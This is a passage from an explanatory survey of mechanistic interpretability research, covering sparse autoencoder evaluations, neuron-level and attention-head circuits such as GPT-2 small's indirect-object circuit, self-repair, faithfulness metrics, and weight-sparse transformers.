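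Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, they compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. Versions whose directions could move by up to 37 degrees, a loose limit, almost matched ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts such as which country Paris is in. Versions with completely frozen directions did worse on editing, at 0.57 to 0.62, and explained 58% of the variance against 85%. They matched an ordinary SAE at detecting concepts with a single entry (0.70 for both), but among 73,728 entries, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, and explicitly don't conclude that the method has failed.

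SAEs look less useful in practical comparisons with other methods. In 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni and colleagues, tested them as a basis for probes, and *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, subtitled "Even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders", tested them for steering. Barez and colleagues agree that supervised methods, such as a linear probe trained on labelled examples, are more direct when researchers know which concept they want, but still recommend SAEs for finding concepts that nobody has labelled. On *AxBench*, PCA, which also needs no labels, did worse than SAEs.

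### Circuits made of neurons

All these methods assume that neurons are poor units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", and "has" to "have" after "The secretary near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the circuit and 40 to test it. A good circuit had to preserve the difference between the two verbs' logits when the researchers fixed every other unit at its average, and removing the circuit had to destroy that difference.

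Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than SAE entries. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to researchers usually treating the MLP's output as "the neurons". By that point, the MLP has mixed its neurons together and written the result in the coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Measuring each neuron's activation before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

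The other choice was how to estimate each unit's importance. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, averages the estimated effect of a small change over several points between the two sentences of a pair. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which treats the nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers for each input and takes one calculation instead of ten. They used this simplification only to choose neurons and ran the final tests on the unmodified model. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests, and the circuits were as small as those made of SAE entries.

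Two hundred neurons are a tiny fraction of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues count one neuron at two positions in the sentence as two units. The SAEs had an advantage because their circuits could include the reconstruction error as a unit, and neurons have no such error. The results also held without paired sentences. They were slightly weaker in two Gemma 2 models, where neurons came close to SAE entries or remained competitive with them. The attention layers ran normally throughout, so the 200 neurons are only the MLPs' part of the mechanism.

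A small circuit doesn't require monosemantic neurons. A polysemantic neuron can do one job reliably in a sentence about secretaries and cars, because most of the other things it responds to are absent, and do a different job in other texts. Several neurons in the agreement circuit seem to work this way. The one with the highest score is strongly positive on the English word "it" and strongly negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another is negative on plural English subjects such as "they" and positive on Spanish and Portuguese plural forms of "to be able to". Plurality may connect these two responses, but calling the neuron a detector of plural English subjects would leave out its response to the Spanish and Portuguese verbs.

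Arora and colleagues also traced addition. The contribution of neuron 10677 in layer 21 separated sums ending in 1 from all other sums almost perfectly, with a score of 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The neuron's description, which a language model wrote from a sample of texts, concerns the word "and" before lists. The description could be wrong. If it is right, the neuron is polysemantic and has a clear role in addition. By contrast, the description of a neuron for sums ending in 7 concerns years such as 2017 and 1797, so "ends in 7" might cover both uses.

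The result weakens the case for SAEs by removing one reason to think researchers need them to find small circuits. But those circuits still aren't easy to understand. When Arora and colleagues also limited the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 of them to preserve more than 80% of the model's performance. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

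Their most readable example comes from the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They traced 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the strength of just one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. Their explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons.

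## Circuits, and why clean ones are hard to find

Arora and colleagues tested whether their 200-neuron circuit preserved the behaviour on its own and whether removing it destroyed the behaviour. A circuit can pass both tests and still be hard to understand. A clean circuit is small, gives every part one describable role, and accounts for the behaviour on all relevant inputs. The modular addition network comes close to having one. The most studied circuit in a language model, found in GPT-2 small, shows most of the ways circuits fall short of this standard.

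### Faithfulness and completeness

Both tests need a score m for the behaviour, such as the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. Let m(M) be the full model's score and m(∅) its score with every unit ablated. Let m(C) be the score with everything except the circuit ablated, and m(M∖C) the score with only the circuit ablated. Arora and colleagues use these definitions:

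faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name.

Suppose the logit for the right answer exceeds the logit for the wrong one by 4.2 in the full model, and by 0.2 when everything is ablated. With the circuit alone, the difference is 3.8, so the circuit's faithfulness is (3.8 − 0.2)/(4.2 − 0.2), or 90%. With only the circuit ablated, the difference is 1.4, so completeness is (1.4 − 0.2)/(4.2 − 0.2), or 30%. If every component added a fixed amount to the difference, the two percentages would sum to 100%, and only 10% of the behaviour would remain after ablating the circuit. The extra 20 points mean that components outside the circuit either duplicate some of its work or contribute more when it is ablated. Someone who had seen only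 the faithfulness score would wrongly expect the behaviour to almost disappear without the circuit.

### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a much-studied circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of such prompts, and the right name's logit is higher by 3.56 on average.

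Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what a head contributes along chosen routes and leaves its other effects alone. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Five of the classes produce the answer as follows:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and add its position to the residual stream.
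2. Induction heads supply the same information by a longer route. Previous-token heads have already copied "John" to the next word, "went", and the induction heads find it there.
3. At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") read this information from the second "John". Their output changes the queries of the name-mover heads.
4. The three name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to earlier names and copy what they find to the output. The changed queries steer them away from "John", so they mostly copy "Mary".

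The S-inhibition heads signal both which name is repeated and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues built prompts that reversed one signal and kept the other, and found that the position signal matters more. The heads therefore largely pass on a word's location instead of the word itself.

The other two classes, negative name movers and backup name movers, are stranger. The two negative name movers attend to names as the name movers do, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to, so they work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model less confident and so limits its loss when it is wrong. They discovered the backup name movers when they ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to copy the name. Wang and colleagues added the eight strongest of these heads to the circuit.

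The finished circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference. This figure covers only the attention heads, because the MLPs ran normally throughout. Ablating every MLP after the first makes the model fail at the task. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful, so faithfulness alone didn't justify including them.

Wang and colleagues used a stricter completeness test than the formula above. They removed the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the full model, and compared the scores. The gap |m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)| should be small for every K within the circuit. When K is the whole circuit, this is the earlier test without the division. The gap was small when they chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads. But when they chose heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.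 These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a weakness. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the prompt, the model rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" instead had no such effect. The circuit doesn't fully explain the result, because it doesn't cover the S-inhibition heads' attention to the second "Mary".

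### The same rule with two heads

In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the task. Each input consists of a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and a separator. The model must output the name that appeared once. Six names give 30 ordered pairs, and either name in a pair can be repeated, so there are 60 possible inputs. The models have an eight-dimensional residual stream and no MLPs or normalisation.

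A model with one attention head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. With two heads in the same layer, and no more parameters, it got all 60 inputs right. One head attends to the first two names, whatever they are, and its output is closest to the sum of their directions. The other attends to the repeated name and the unrepeated one, and its output is closest to the difference between the right name's direction and the wrong one's. When the residual stream adds the two outputs, the wrong name roughly cancels:

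(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

The heads' roles aren't fully separate, since the second head's output also points partly along the sum. Every training batch contained all 60 inputs, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model could handle unseen pairs of names.

Both models apply the same rule, but GPT-2 small has a harder problem. In the symbolic version, the repeated name is always the fourth token. Wang and colleagues' prompts came from 15 sentence templates, so GPT-2 small has to find names at varying positions among other words. It also has to predict that a name is likely to come next. On average, it gives the right name a probability of only 49%.

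However, Wang and colleagues' circuit doesn't have to explain that last step. They ablated heads by replacing their outputs with the average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This preserves anything a head contributes about grammar, including that a name comes next. Their circuit therefore covers only the choice of name, which brings it closer to Adhikari's task.

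The mechanisms still differ. Adhikari's second head lowers the wrong name's logit, while GPT-2 small's negative heads lower the right one's. Adhikari suggests that circuits in pretrained models may be overly complex because those models have to do many tasks. The comparison can't establish this, since the two models also differ in size, depth and range of inputs. It does show that a very small circuit can implement the rule, so the rule can't explain why GPT-2 small uses 26 heads.

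Even in the symbolic setting, the circuit depends on the architecture. Adhikari also trained a model with one head in each of two layers. When he removed the first layer's output from the second head's queries, accuracy fell by about 100%. Like GPT-2 small, this model uses an earlier head to change where a later head attends, which the one-layer model can't do.

### When other heads compensate

The backup name movers are an example of self-repair, in which later components make up for an ablated one. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout during training, which would favor models with backup components. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. In their examples, the model was completing a factual statement, and ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more to the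 answer.

They measured each layer's importance by how much its output directly raises the logit of the model's top answer, and by how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated. The second number should usually be at least as large, since ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers that depend on its output. But the second number was smaller in most layers and on most prompts, so ablation alone would have underestimated the importance of many layers.

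Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was partial and erratic. On some tokens, removing a head had its full direct effect, and on others the model did better without the head.

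Some of this compensation happens without any backup component. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. Suppose the right token's logit is 10 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 9.5, and a 2% amplification raises that to 9.69, so the logit drops by only 0.31. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

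Another source is erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The measurement is the same as if another component had partly replaced the head, even though none has. Different neurons do this on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

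Cancellation of this kind may be routine in newer models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream while the model runs normally. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one added. The average cosine between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, whereas two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B would typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. The effect was absent early in training and appeared later. In causal tests, the correction grew roughly linearly with the strength of the previous layer's output. A circuit diagram that shows only what a layer adds would therefore include material that the next layer removes. GPT-2 is one of the two families without this effect, so its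 circuits may be a poor guide to how much correction to expect in other models.

Rushing and Nanda partly defend circuit analysis, arguing that a researcher looking for a circuit needs to know only whether a component is important, not exactly how important. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important head will normally still stand out after losing part of its measured effect. This argument holds when repair is partial, but the 5% drop in GPT-2 small was close to complete repair. In that case, Wang and colleagues already knew about the name movers, because path patching measures a head's direct effect on the logits. Using both measures, and ablating similar heads together, therefore catches much of what single ablations miss. However, it also makes the circuit larger by adding heads that do little on the task until another component fails.

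### Heads that serve several behaviours

Rushing and Nanda report that on more varied text, the backup heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. They propose that an early head that copies the name also leaves a signal that the job is done, so later heads capable of the same job don't do it. On this account, "backup" describes what these heads do on one kind of prompt. In support of the proposal, the backup heads also copied names when given the residual stream that the name movers read.

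*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) tested how far such sharing goes by comparing indirect object identification with Colored Objects, a task in which the model names the colour of one object in a list. About 78% of the most important attention heads were the same for both tasks. A "name mover" head is evidently not specific to names, and ablating it to study one behaviour would damage the other.

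Sharing also helps researchers, because they can test an explanation on a task it wasn't built for. In the Colored Objects task, some of the parts that inhibit wrong answers in the name task were inactive. When the researchers intervened to make them behave as they do in the name task, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the name-task circuit. If a modest set of parts recurs in many behaviours, researchers won't have to start again for each one.

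But a recurring component doesn't always do the same thing. Induction heads normally help the model continue a repeated sequence, while in Wang and colleagues' circuit they supply the position of the first "John". A catalogue of heads would have to list what each one does in each context, which makes it longer and harder to check.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

A faithfulness score depends on how the researcher removes, or ablates, a component. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices this involves, including whether to ablate whole heads or single connections, what to replace the removed activation with, and whether to ablate a head at every token position. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices.

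Miller and colleagues then rescored the circuit for indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues had arrived at 87% by ablating whole heads, replacing their outputs with averages, and distinguishing between token positions. Under other combinations of these choices, the same circuit scored above 100%, meaning that it gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did, or below 0%, meaning that it scored the wrong name higher. The median was well over 100% when Miller and colleagues ablated connections at specific positions, which they consider the closest match to what Wang and colleagues had claimed about the circuit.

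A circuit's score also depends on whether the researcher averages across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Both total 4.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. The circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt, but averaging first hides this. Miller and colleagues found similar variation in the real circuit, with a few prompts scoring tens of thousands of per cent.

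Better measurement can't remove the ambiguity entirely. They showed this with a transformer whose weights came from a compiled program that outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection in it carries only information about position, which is the same for every input of a given length. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another input of the same length changes nothing, so this test excludes it from the circuit. Replacing the activation with zeros destroys the position information and breaks the program, so the connection counts as part of the circuit under this second test. The two tests disagree, and both are correct, even though we know exactly how the program works.

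Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation is part of the definition of the task. A researcher studying the circuit for indirect objects should replace activations with zeros to include the decision to output a name, or with averages over similar sentences to isolate the choice between names. Once they matched the definition of the correct circuit to the ablation used in the search, three automatic search methods recovered it perfectly in two compiled models. Treating the ablation as part of the task works well for comparing circuits, provided that researchers state their choices, but it doesn't help with the variation between prompts, which remains when the method is fixed.

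The choice of prompts can also change which circuit a search finds. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that using different examples of the same concept can produce a substantially different circuit, and cites a 2025 study in which paraphrasing the prompts had the same effect. It proposes a search method with guarantees about how stable the circuit is when the examples change. This would rule out circuits that depend on a few chosen sentences, but a stable circuit could still be one of several that fit the model's behavior.

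### Several explanations for one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looks for competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers tested every possible circuit in it by deleting the rest of the network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly.

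Each circuit also had many interpretations. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, for example as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". A single neuron can also be interpreted as more than one gate. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if everything above 0.5 counts as "on", but AND if the cut-off is 1.5. For each circuit, Méloux and colleagues listed every way to interpret the neurons as gates that was consistent with their activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

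Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit didn't produce a single explanation either. Méloux and colleagues took two ways of computing XOR and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They tested each match by patching activations and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. In all, 159 matches passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. Checking every possible input helps a lot with modular addition, where the Clock and Pizza algorithms predict different logits, but it can't distinguish between these XOR explanations because they all agree with the network on all four combinations of inputs.

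Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that Méloux and colleagues found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because less of the network was unused. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which have a great deal to learn, but they are also vastly larger, and nobody can run the same exhaustive count on them.

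How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge a pragmatic view that an explanation only needs to predict behaviour or allow someone to control it. On this view, two circuits that serve the purpose equally well are equally acceptable, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The pragmatic view is less reassuring if the circuits agree on the tested inputs but disagree on others, as they might in a language model.

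Another response is to set stricter criteria for explanations. The 85 circuits only had to work on their own, which is a test of faithfulness. Also requiring an account of what the excluded neurons do, and why leaving them out is justified, would probably eliminate many of these circuits. Méloux and colleagues favour such criteria but doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would work, because a circuit with one more neuron might be the better description.

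### The cost of searching

Finding the smallest circuit is a hard problem. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets, too many to try them all. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that an algorithm that avoids most of that work is very unlikely to exist for circuits in general, although such algorithms exist for many other problems with huge numbers of candidates.

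It is NP-hard to decide whether a multilayer perceptron contains a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the full network, either on a single input or on every possible input. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can always answer either question in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size.

Adolfi and colleagues' proof turns a known hard problem into a circuit search. The problem is to determine whether a network of people, some of whom know each other, contains a group of k people who all know one another. They showed how to build a perceptron with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other and two more, with weights chosen so that a sufficient circuit of k(k−1)/2 + k + 2 neurons exists exactly when such a group does. For a group of three, the circuit has three neurons for people, three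 for pairs and the two extra ones, or eight in total. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also find such groups quickly.

Finding circuits remains hard even if we look only for small ones or limit the size of the weights. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that finding a circuit close to the smallest size is intractable. Transformers contain perceptrons, so using a transformer doesn't avoid the problem in general.

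These results concern the worst case. The networks in the proof are built to encode hard puzzles, and a trained language model may be much easier to search. In practice, researchers score each component's importance and keep the highest-scoring ones, which is how Arora and colleagues found their 200 neurons. Such methods may still work on real models, since the proofs show only that no efficient method is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every network. If a search returns a large circuit, a much smaller one may still exist.

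Checking that a circuit is complete also takes a lot of computation. The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit have about 67 million subsets, even without counting token positions separately, and each subset needs testing on many prompts. They had to sample, and their random samples made the circuit look complete when a more directed search found serious gaps. Checking that no single part is superfluous takes much less computation. A researcher can remove the components one at a time and confirm that each removal hurts performance on a fixed set of prompts. Even if a circuit passes this test, a smaller one made of different parts could still do the same job.

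## Language models trained with sparse weights

Adhikari's two-head model does not explain why GPT-2 small uses 26 attention heads to choose between two names. Language may be so complex that any model able to predict it needs complicated circuits, even for simple behaviours. Or ordinary training may spread each computation over many weights, for instance through superposition, because nothing in the training objective discourages it. To separate these explanations, researchers can train models on the same text in different ways and compare the circuits of those that predict it equally well. If one model's circuits are much smaller, then predicting the text that well does not require the larger ones.

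Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made this comparison at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using transformers in which nearly every weight is zero.

### Training with one weight in a thousand

The models resemble GPT-2 but were trained on Python code generated by larger language models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. Each training step ended by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights kept fell from 100% over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. In most parts of the network, the models also kept only the largest quarter of the activations.

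In a transformer trained with sparse weights, most weights are zero, so each neuron can read only a few entries of the residual stream, whereas a neuron in an ordinary transformer can read all of them. Spreading a concept over many entries uses more nonzero weights and leaves fewer for other computations, so training favours giving the concept a few entries of its own. The zero weights also give the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating it would make most of them nonzero.

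Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the type of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to choose between `.add` and `+=`, depending on whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average over the training data.

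These circuits are made of much smaller units than attention heads. A node is a single neuron, one entry of a query, key or value vector, or one read from or write to an entry of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. By comparison, each of the 26 heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects contains about 197,000 weights.

On average, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model (one with mostly nonzero weights) that predicted code about equally well. Ablating only a sparse model's circuit for a task badly damaged the model's performance on that task. Among models with the same number of nonzero weights, wider ones had lower loss and smaller circuits, as one would expect if crowding were part of the problem.

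Measuring circuit size by counting edges favours the sparse model, since every node in a dense model has far more connections. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) instead counted nodes in models trained on short stories. The sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense ones for choosing "he" or "she" and for a simplified version of indirect object identification. Only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits for telling questions from statements, and the difference was smaller than on the other tasks.

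### Closing a string

The simplest circuit that Gao and colleagues explained closes strings. In the code it handles, the opening quotation mark shares a token with a bracket, so the model sees either `("` or `('`, and it has to finish with `")` or `')`. The circuit works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either type. Another gives a positive signal for `("` and a negative one for `('`.
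2. Much later, in layer 10, an attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. The query at the last token is practically constant, so the head attends to the opening quotation mark wherever it is.
3. The head copies the value to the last position. A positive value raises the logit of `")`, and a negative one raises the logit of `')`.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Only 41 edges, including those 9, connect its two neurons and attention channels to the rest of the network. A single MLP neuron in GPT-2 small has 1,536 edges. Because there are so few connections to follow, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that researchers could find such a circuit from the weights alone, without choosing a task first. Some, but not all, of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data.

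### Counting brackets

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with `]` or, if the list is inside another list, with `]]`. One channel detects opening brackets. A head in layer 2 attends equally to every token so far, so it outputs the average of that signal, which the model uses as a measure of nesting depth. If this measure exceeds a threshold, a head in layer 4 raises the logit of `]]`. Otherwise, that head attends to an "attention sink", a built-in alternative that contributes nothing.

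An average depends on both the number of brackets and the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and the model correctly predicts `]]`. Two among 40 give 0.05, so the model should mistake the nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, and the full model made this mistake. They could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list.

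Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This suggests that they too count by averaging, although another mechanism could have the same weakness. In either case, a circuit found in a sparse model correctly predicted an unexpected failure in dense ones.

The finished diagram, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, is simpler than the model. Gao and colleagues made it that small by removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling two activations to compensate. They checked that this was reasonable, since rescaling can hide superposition. The channels in the diagram have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the omitted parts have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be difficult to trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

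The researchers explained three circuits by hand, choosing tasks that looked simple. Each circuit took about a day of work. They could explain only in outline how the third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. In circuits for more complex tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

### Circuits that the model does not use

A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the model uses. Drori tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" if a sentence begins with a man's name and "when" if it begins with a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the right answer more than 95% of the time. Choosing the correct pronoun, a task the model does perform, needed about 10 nodes.

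Another test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the answer ("him") should match the gender of the first name. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it did not rely on this shortcut. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that almost always failed on those prompts.

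The rescaling step that causes some self-repair is also part of the problem, because it lets the few remaining nodes have an effect that would otherwise take many. When Drori fixed the amount of rescaling at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger.

Drori attributes these failures to the pruning method, not to sparse training. The failures alone also don't explain the 16-fold difference, because Gao and colleagues pruned their dense and sparse models in the same way. It is not known whether the difference would remain under a more faithful method. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet a stricter standard, under which replacing an irrelevant node with its value from any other text should make no difference. The account of bracket counting has stronger support, because it predicted errors in the full model.

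### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without using circuits or tasks. They set one MLP weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions of those places, each as a short Python function. For example, one function returns true when the token is "import" or "from".

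To test a description of a weight, the researchers kept the weight only at positions where the description's function was true. This had to recover at least 75% of the performance lost by removing the weight everywhere. Keeping the weight only where the function was false could recover at most 25%. They also rejected functions that were true at more than half of all positions, because a description that covers nearly every position would pass too easily.

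| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on the original text | Nonzero weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on short stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training data. In the dense one, most descriptions that worked at first later failed on new text. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the four models.

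Removing a single weight from a dense model usually changes very little, leaving less of an effect to describe. This makes the test harder for dense models, but small effects are also what one would expect if these models spread their computations over many weights. Even in the best sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable description. Some of them might have roles that a short function of nearby tokens can't express, such as responding to any mention of a person. The descriptions that pass the test specify when a weight matters, but not what it computes.

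### Making existing models sparser

Dense models take far less compute to run than sparse ones, so Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two to correspond, using "bridges" that translate the activations of one model into those of the other before each attention and MLP layer. A run that starts in one model and switches to the other through a bridge should end with the dense model's prediction.

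Gao and colleagues tested the bridges with two edits, both in four-layer models. In the first, they gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark to "single" and used a bridge to translate that change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. The second edit, which concerned whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The edits show that the bridges can find directions that influence the dense model's output, but the dense model may compute those directions with a different circuit from the sparse model's.

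In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave each attention connection between two tokens in existing models a gate that could close it completely. They then continued training to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss close to its original value. GPT-2's loss went from 3.48 to about 3.50 with only 0.22% of its attention connections active. The loss of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-7B went from 2.25 to about 2.29 with 0.44% active. Circuits for particular tasks had up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. The training changes the model, so these circuits don't explain the original GPT-2. But the results suggest that most of its attention connections were unnecessary for predicting text about as well, at least on the 64-token passages in the experiment.

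In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) roughly preserved the model's function while approximating a weight matrix W as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of A, paired with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few places and writes to a few others. They replaced one matrix at a time in GPT-2 small and in Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. At equal loss, their circuits needed fewer edges than circuits made of transcoder entries. Exact factorisations with dense A and B needed more edges, so the advantage came from the zeros and not just from factoring the matrix.

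Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. The loss was 3.90 before they retrained the nonzero values and 3.44 afterward. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, using about 140 times as many tokens. But only about 68% of the weights in that comparison were zero, far fewer than in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. A circuit with fewer edges can also still have units that are hard to interpret. In one circuit, Yan and colleagues inspected six units and could connect only four to numbers, quantities or measurements.

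Deleting weights from a trained model may not make it easier to reverse-engineer. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from an image classifier and retrained it to recover accuracy. The circuits for recognising particular classes then had about 3 or 9 times fewer weights, respectively, which is roughly what deleting weights everywhere would produce. They had at least as many nodes as before, and often slightly more. This was a vision model with far more nonzero weights than OpenAI's sparsest models, but the result shows why having fewer weights in a circuit is weak evidence on its own that the computation has become simpler.

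### One layer in two forms

The most controlled test of spreading used a model with sparse activations instead of sparse weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active contribute at each token.

One hundred of the sparse model's neurons averaged 86.6% on the kind of interpretability score used for sparse autoencoders, where chance is 50%. A dense model with the same loss scored 60.5%, and one with as many neurons as the sparse model scored 66.7%, so extra width alone did little to make neurons readable. In the sparse model, a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a single prediction, such as "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to".

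Korznikov and colleagues then trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. The dense layer copied the sparse layer's output with an error of about 8%, but its neurons were heavily polysemantic. One neuron combined parts of the body after "own", verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon".

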